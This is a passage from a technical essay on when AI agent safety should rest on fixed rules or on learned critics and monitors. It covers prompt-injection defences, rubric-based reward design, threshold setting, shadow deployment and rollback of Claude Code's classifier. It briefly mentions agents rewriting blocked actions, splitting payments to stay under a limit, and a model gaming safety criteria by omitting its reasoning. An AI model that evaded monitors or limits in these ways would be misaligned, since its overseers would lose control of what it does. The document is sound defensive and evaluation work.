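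Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, which included a rule checker, guard models and Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Wu and colleagues designed the tasks so that the harm would not show in the command text, which suits a system that observes effects. On a broader benchmark the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks for Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% for existing systems.

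When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell but false alarms did not. The trial run also can't include sending an email or a payment, because neither can be undone. Caper therefore turns off the network during the trial run, so when an action would reach beyond the machine, the approver sees only the attempt, not its effects.

### Rules that follow the data

*Information-flow control* sets fixed rules for data that leaves the machine. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how every piece of data carries labels for how secret it is and whether its source is trustworthy. Before a tool sends data out, a program checks that every recipient may read it. Suppose Ana and Ben may read a salary file, and Ana and Carl may read some meeting notes. A summary of both may go only to Ana. The program will not send it to Carl, even if the wording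 looks harmless and the agent gives persuasive reasons.

The labels are of little use if hostile text can take over the agent's planning. CaMeL, a design from 2025, therefore has one language model write the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside text. A second model reads that text but cannot call tools. This makes planning harder because the first model has to write code for tool outputs it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the design needs a description of every tool's output format to be reasonably useful, and describes providing these as a modest, one-time job.

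*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. The checks blocked every attack, but CaMeL's ability to complete tasks collapsed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss in task completion for FIDES, a related system that selectively hides untrusted data from the planner.

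Fixed rules cannot settle some cases. If a user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the instructions in the file have the user's authority, and a label cannot show which of them the user would have rejected. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same kind of unsettled case in four independently built systems, and attributes it to a limit of the approach. Such cases should go to a critic or a person.

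A classifier can also do very well against planted instructions. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same generation of models with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attempts were also 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. An information-flow rule gives a stronger assurance within its scope because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

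### RUBAS and its checkable rubrics

The same division can apply to the score that trains an agent. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each training task its own rubric, with criteria grouped into four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what it passes to them, what it tells the user, and how helpful it is. A criterion might require the agent to call a search tool before a payment tool, or to keep a password out of an email. Programs check every criterion except whether a response is a refusal. For that, the paper uses a guard model instead of a word list.

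An agent that meets a weighted share p of the criteria in a dimension scores 2p − 1 on it, which ranges from −1 to 1. The reward is the weighted average of its scores on the four dimensions. On harmful tasks, the weights are 3 for tool use, 0.5 for what the agent passes to the tools, 2.5 for the response and 0 for helpfulness.

An agent that avoids every forbidden tool but gives the user harmful instructions, failing all the criteria for its response, scores (3 + 0.5 − 2.5)/6 ≈ 0.17. An agent that also fails every criterion for tool use scores (−3 + 0.5 − 2.5)/6 ≈ −0.83. A coarser rule, which gives 1 for refusing without calling a tool and 0 for anything else, scores both agents 0. Training compares eight attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so if all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task.

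Loye and colleagues compared their rubrics with that coarse rule and with a guard model that scores each attempt as safe or unsafe. They used 2,353 synthetic tasks, 2,000 of them harmful. The table gives the average risk score on four safety benchmarks (lower is better) and the score on a test of ordinary tool use.

| Training | Qwen3-8B risk | Qwen3-8B tool use | Qwen3-14B risk | Qwen3-14B tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash risk | GLM-4.7-Flash tool use |
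|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| Coarse rule | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| Guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Rubrics | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% | 28.2% | 71.0% |

On Qwen3-8B, the written rule and the learned guard model scored within two points of each other, and the rubrics scored eight points higher than the better of the two. Finer criteria therefore mattered more here than whether the judge was written or learned. On the larger Qwen model, the rubrics beat the rule by only 1.6 points.

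GLM-4.7-Flash collapsed when trained with either coarse reward. It repeated text or stopped calling tools, and did so again with two other random seeds. Its risk score was still better than with the rubrics because an agent that cannot use tools does little damage, so choosing a model by safety benchmarks alone would have favoured the broken one.

More criteria did not always make the agent safer. When Loye and colleagues removed the criteria for responses, the safety score of Qwen3-8B fell from 84.1% to 72.1%. Removing the criteria for what the agent passes to its tools raised the safety score to 90.3%, but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8 points.

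The scoring is almost entirely fixed, but a language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the tasks and the rubrics. The learned judgement therefore goes into drafting the criteria rather than grading the attempts. This is an advantage because people can read the criteria before training starts and the model being trained cannot influence them. When people revised a sample of 200 rubrics, their versions were generally stricter. Loye and colleagues had to add a penalty for empty reasoning, since a model could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by leaving out its reasoning.

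### Turning preferences back into rules

Breaking a judgement into small questions is an older idea. In 2024, OpenAI described *rule-based rewards* for safety training. According to *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), OpenAI split its policy into simple propositions about a response and fitted a linear model that combined them into a reward. A proposition might be that the response refuses, or that it lectures the user. People chose the propositions, and fitting the model to data set their weights.

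Wang and Xiong go further and derive the rules from data. A reasoning model is given 256 pairs of responses in which the preferred one is known. It explains each preference step by step, extracts rules from these explanations, and merges duplicates, which leaves 1% to 2% of the original list. One remaining rule is that the assistant should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. During training, a smaller language model judges whether a response satisfies each rule, yes or no, and the share of rules satisfied is added to an ordinary reward model's score.

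A model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. The rate was 14.5% or 16.5% in versions that left out the rescaling of the rule score, the verifier's instruction to demand concise answers, or both, so the gain depended on choices people made by hand. During a second pass through the data, two of the three comparison models got worse on the preference test, while the model with extracted rules held steady. This suggests less reward hacking, but each measurement used only 128 examples.

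People can read and edit the extracted rules, which is an improvement over a reward model's weights, but the rules are not fixed in the way a spending limit is. When Wang and Xiong ran the verifier on the same question 100 times with some randomness, it returned its more common answer only about 83% of the time. Turning the randomness off, as they did in training, makes the verdicts repeatable but does not show that they are right. Rules such as "ask when the request is ambiguous" belong with the critic, because someone has to judge what counts as ambiguous.

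### Hard constraints beside judgement

The same choice arises in instructions for a model's character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two approaches, clear rules and cultivated judgement, and mostly relies on judgement. Anthropic argues that rules may not cover unforeseen situations, and that Claude is capable enough to be treated like an experienced professional rather than given a rigid checklist.

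Anthropic sets a few *hard constraints* on high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in. It says bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that people or models can apply them badly in unexpected situations. Testability matters most for rare disasters. When an action is forbidden outright, a tester needs only one instance to prove a failure. If the model were allowed to take that action for good enough reasons, the tester would have to argue about the reasons, and a capable model can nearly always supply some.

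A hard constraint in a constitution is text that the model has to be trained to follow, so it does not block actions the way a gate in code does. Claude Code's "hard denies" fall between the two. Its classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. The prohibitions are fixed, but the classifier is a learned critic that has to recognise the forbidden action, and it can miss one. Where a program can recognise the action, such as a payment above a limit, enforcing the prohibition in code removes that source of error.

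### When a rule repays its drafting cost

Legal scholars have long debated how much to decide in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before anyone acts, while a court settles what a standard means afterwards. Rules cost more to draft. Standards cost more each time someone has to apply them or work out what they require. A rule is therefore worth drafting if the number of similar cases exceeds

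(extra cost of drafting the rule) / (saving per case).

If a rule takes 40 hours longer to draft than a standard but saves three minutes per case, it makes up the extra drafting time after 800 cases. This favours rules for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards otherwise.

A critic changes this calculation because it applies a standard far more cheaply than a court can. If drafting and testing a rule costs $2,000 and the critic costs a tenth of a cent per action, the rule has to replace two million verdicts before it saves money. Saving money on verdicts will therefore seldom justify writing a rule for an agent. Better reasons to write one are that the rule prevents errors the critic would make, or that users need to know beforehand what the agent will do.

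Rules may not have to be drafted all at once if they can be developed case by case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares an AI model to a judge, who starts from the written rules, looks at how earlier cases applied them and extends the pattern to a new case. Each decision makes the rule's meaning more specific and guides later ones. The work of interpreting a rule is then spread over the cases that arise, so nobody has to settle cases that never occur.

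Precedents have the same weakness as demonstrations, because several rules may fit all of them. Caputo's judge then turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and gives reasons that later judges can use. The argument relies on an analogy with courts, whose decisions can be appealed, and it includes no experiment showing that models decide better with precedents.

Still, a developer can use the idea to divide the work between rules and the critic. Whenever reviewers overrule the critic, they can record the session, their decision and the reason, both to retrain the critic and to look for patterns. Suppose they review 30 attempts to delete remote branches. If every decision depended on whether the user had named the branch, the developer can write a fixed rule, because a program can check that. If the decisions depended on what each user meant by "old" branches, the critic should keep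 judging these attempts.

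## Working the decision through with numbers

An agent has to meet many conditions, such as keeping to a budget or refusing to help with weapons. For each one, a developer can choose between a rule and a critic, and can settle most of these choices by answering six questions. The early questions take little work to answer and sometimes make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Can a program check the condition directly? Write the rule, run it on labelled cases and sort its mistakes by cause. If the program can read the quantity that matters, keep the rule and stop here.
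2. Do the examples settle the boundary? Have two people label the same cases independently, then train several critics on the labels. If the people disagree, rewrite the policy. If only the critics disagree, label more cases of that kind.
3. Does the critic beat the rule on shifted data? Compare their recall and false alarm rates on sources left out of training, at a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. Does the critic invent violations? Delete the lines that justify each flag, run the critic again and have people judge the flags that remain.
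5. Will anything be optimised against the critic? Training counts, and so do attackers and agents that rewrite blocked actions. Try it on a small scale and have people label the results. If the critic's scores rise while people's ratings do not, retrain the critic alongside the model or keep it out of training.
6. What does a miss cost? Express the cost in false alarms, then work out what each system's mistakes would cost on an ordinary day.

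Whoever bears the consequences should answer the last question before anyone sees the results for the third. Otherwise it is tempting to choose an answer that favours a critic the team has already built.

### A case where the critic wins

The figures here are illustrative. A service handles one million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The rule catches 60% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless ones, while the critic catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.05%. A miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

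| Per day | Rule | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 60 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 3,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2% | 16% |
| Cost, in false alarms | about 43,000 | about 5,500 |

Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1, so most flags are wrong under either system, even with such low false alarm rates. A reviewer would read 51 of the rule's flags for each harmful exchange, compared with about 6 of the critic's. Long runs of false alarms probably make reviewers careless. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

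The last row of the table comes from

cost = harmful exchanges × miss rate × cost of a miss + harmless exchanges × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

The critic raises 2,500 fewer false alarms a day than the rule, and that many false alarms are as bad as 2.5 misses. It could therefore miss 42.5 harmful exchanges a day before it did as badly as the rule, so it is the better choice as long as its recall stays above about 57.5%, slightly below the rule's own recall. If a miss were only as bad as 100 false alarms, the break-even recall would be 35%. If a miss were as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the break-even recall would be almost exactly 60%, because the avoided false alarms would offset only a small fraction of one miss.

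Often one system catches more and also raises more false alarms. The choice then depends on how many extra false alarms it raises for each extra catch. Claude Code's classifier has two stages, and Anthropic published figures for the first stage alone (6.6% of dangerous actions missed, 8.5% of harmless ones blocked) and for both together (17% and 0.4%). In a million actions with 100 dangerous ones, adding the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. The second stage is worth adding unless one miss is worse than about 7,800 false alarms. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the threshold would be about 780. These estimates are rough because both miss rates are based on only 52 real cases.

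The harm from a false alarm also varies. In Claude Code it is usually a single retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another approach. For Fable 5, some of the harm was lost business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of its interventions.

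### Setting the threshold

The critic's two error rates depend on its threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team minimised a weighted sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, with more weight on false alarms.

A low base rate of harmful exchanges can make the false alarm rate matter more than the miss rate, even for a safeguard. In the illustrative case, one percentage point of miss rate means one missed harmful exchange a day, a loss of 1,000. One percentage point of false alarm rate means about 10,000 false alarms a day, a loss of about 10,000. The false alarm rate should therefore have ten times the weight of the miss rate, even though a single miss is 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm.

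Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on one dataset and measured errors on datasets with different distributions, such as much longer prompts. *AgentRedBench* (2026) evaluates critics that look for instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools. It also fixes the threshold before the final test, so a developer who used that threshold on similar data would get the published error rates.

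*AgentRedBench* picks the threshold with the highest F1, which doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. If a stricter threshold in the illustrative case gave 70% recall and only 50 false alarms a day, F1 would rise from 0.27 to 0.64, but the daily cost would rise from 5,500 to about 30,000.

Developers who can't agree on how bad each kind of error is can fix one error rate and minimise the other. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their second-stage classifier so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods and finds that calibrating a single threshold is simple and works well, but warns that the quality of the underlying score limits how well the monitor can perform.

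### A case where the rule wins

Suppose an agent may spend at most $500 on any purchase and attempts 2,000 purchases above that limit in a year. A program that compares each amount with $500 stops all 2,000, while a critic with a recall of 99.5% misses 10.

This critic has far higher recall than the one in the previous case, but the rule is still the better choice. The rule catches every violation and raises no false alarms, because its limit defines what counts as a violation. No critic with recall below 100% would be worth using here, and asking the first of the six questions would have shown this before anyone trained one.

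The rule catches every breach only if it reads the actual charge at the moment of payment. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three toolkits for building agents, including one from the payments company Stripe. By default, all three control which tools an agent can use, which is different from authorising each payment. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a gate that checks the actual values in every call and refuses any it cannot authorise.

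An agent could also stay under the limit by making three payments of $400. The developer can prevent this with a short, testable rule that limits the running total, and can add similar rules for foreign currencies and for two agents spending from one budget.

### How much testing a claim needs

A critic with miss rate p catches all of n independent violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 violations, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean run of 300 therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The upper limit after n trials without a miss is about 3/n, so supporting a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and below 0.01% about 30,000. If the critic misses one violation during the test, the number of trials needed to support the 1% limit rises from about 300 to 473.

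Deciding to switch can take much less testing than establishing that the critic misses only 5% of harmful exchanges. In the first case, the critic only has to beat the break-even recall of 57.5%. Catching at least 16 of 20 harmful exchanges is enough to show this at the same level of confidence, since a critic with exactly the break-even recall would do so only about 3% of the time. A critic with a true recall of 95% would almost always pass.

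These calculations assume independent trials, but Anthropic's 720 failed attacks on auto mode were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the attacks were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between. Actions from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so Ji and colleagues resampled whole prompts to calculate confidence intervals in their test of auto mode.

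The result also applies only to cases like those tested. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) tests a fixed filter on samples built from templates. It calculates that no false alarms in 10,000 samples would put the rate below 0.0384% (the 3/n shortcut gives 0.03% because it considers only one side of the interval). But it warns that such a test cannot show how the filter would handle kinds of hostile content it was not tuned for, and it adds a separate test with text from ten language models. Test conditions can also distort the results. One version of the system included a monitor that treats 60 requests a minute as suspicious. The test sent about 250 samples a second, so the monitor raised many false alarms about the test itself.

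Harmful cases are hard to collect. At a rate of 100 per million exchanges, finding 300 by random sampling would mean labelling about three million. Developers therefore rely mostly on planted violations and known attacks.

### Running the critic beside the rule

Before switching, a developer can run the critic in a *shadow deployment*, where the rule still decides what to block and the critic's verdicts only go to a log. The log should hold the rule's verdict, the critic's verdict and score, the versions of the critic and the policy, and enough of the exchange for a person to judge it.

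Only the exchanges on which the critic and the rule disagree matter for the choice between them. In the first case, suppose the critic catches 57 of the 60 harmful exchanges that the rule catches, and 38 of the 40 that the rule misses. Suppose also that they share 200 false alarms.

| | Flagged by the critic alone | Flagged by the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38 | 3 |
| Harmless | 300 | 2,800 |

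The critic catches 35 more harmful exchanges and raises 2,500 fewer false alarms, which is worth 37,500 a day. This equals the difference between the two totals in the earlier table, and we can calculate it without finding the two harmful exchanges that both systems missed.

People could label the 338 exchanges that only the critic flagged and a random 300 of the 2,803 that only the rule flagged, rather than all 3,141 disagreements. If none of those 300 is harmful, probably no more than about 1% of the 2,803 are, which is 28. Even if 28 are harmful, the critic would catch ten more harmful exchanges a day than the rule. The labellers should not know which system raised each flag.

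*McNemar's test* is a standard way to check whether such a difference is more than luck. It compares how the disagreements split with how coin tosses would, and coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 38 to 3 about once in a hundred million tries. The same test can be applied to Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The 137 commands that both blocked and the 110 that neither blocked don't affect the comparison.

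A silent run can expose faults that offline tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a system that looks for signs of fabrication in an agent's output. On its first live run, a rule against repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, and it would have done so every day if left unchanged. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the system then ran silently for 26 days without an alarm. They had registered that period in advance and decided which days to exclude before they read the data, so they could not stop the trial when the results happened to look good.

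The 26 quiet days are evidence about false alarms but provide little evidence about misses, because there may have been nothing to catch. The system caught all six failures in its offline tests, but six out of six only supports a recall of at least about 61%. Similarly, the silent run by Cunningham and colleagues does not by itself show how many of its flags were correct.

Another critic can look for harmful exchanges that neither system flags. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June. After each response, the model that wrote it gets a short instruction to assess the conversation. On Fable 5 this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. At a million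 exchanges a day, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which is too many for blocking but more manageable in a review queue, since each assessment includes a priority score.

A silent critic never blocks anything, so you can't learn from its log how agents or attackers would react to being blocked. The next step is to let the critic decide for a small share of traffic. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in stages, starting with individual and team plans. It stayed optional for large organisations at first so that their administrators could review the change.

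### When to go back

After the critic replaces the old rule, the rule should keep running without being enforced, with a setting that restores it at once. Going back makes sense only if the rule would now do better than the critic, so the break-even figures should determine when to switch back.

To check recall, the developer could plant 100 new violations each week and restore the rule if the critic catches fewer than 80. This test would almost never fail a critic whose recall is still 95% or pass one whose recall has fallen to 57.5%.

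In the first case, false alarms are seldom a reason to return to the hand-written rule. They would have to rise from 500 to 38,000 a day before the rule became the better choice. A smaller rise still annoys users, but the remedy is to adjust the critic's threshold or retrain it.

If a request that the critic is known to block gets through or leaves no log entry, the critic may not be running. The developer should restore the rule immediately, then investigate. With a daily test, the fault that Constantin describes would probably have shown up within a day.

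Changes in traffic are less obvious. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends running a second classifier, which attackers have not learned to fool, alongside the first. The developer measures how often the two disagree on harmless traffic, sets a limit that gives an acceptable false alarm rate, and responds when disagreement stays above it. The paper advises caution with these alarms, so it is better to respond by labelling a fresh sample than by switching automatically.

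Relabelling may show that a repair is enough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) puts a small correction layer around the classifier, adjusts that layer as traffic changes, and retrains the classifier only if the adjustment fails within a fixed budget of labels.

The response to a newly discovered attack should depend on the damage it makes possible. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards. The score depends on how much the attack adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Restoring the old rule helps only if the rule stops the attack. If it doesn't, the developer can add a narrow rule against that attack while retraining the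 critic.

Claude Code also stops relying on the classifier alone after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, within a session, and asks the user to approve actions. This limits the damage from a classifier that keeps blocking harmless work, and gives an agent fewer attempts to find a way around the classifier.
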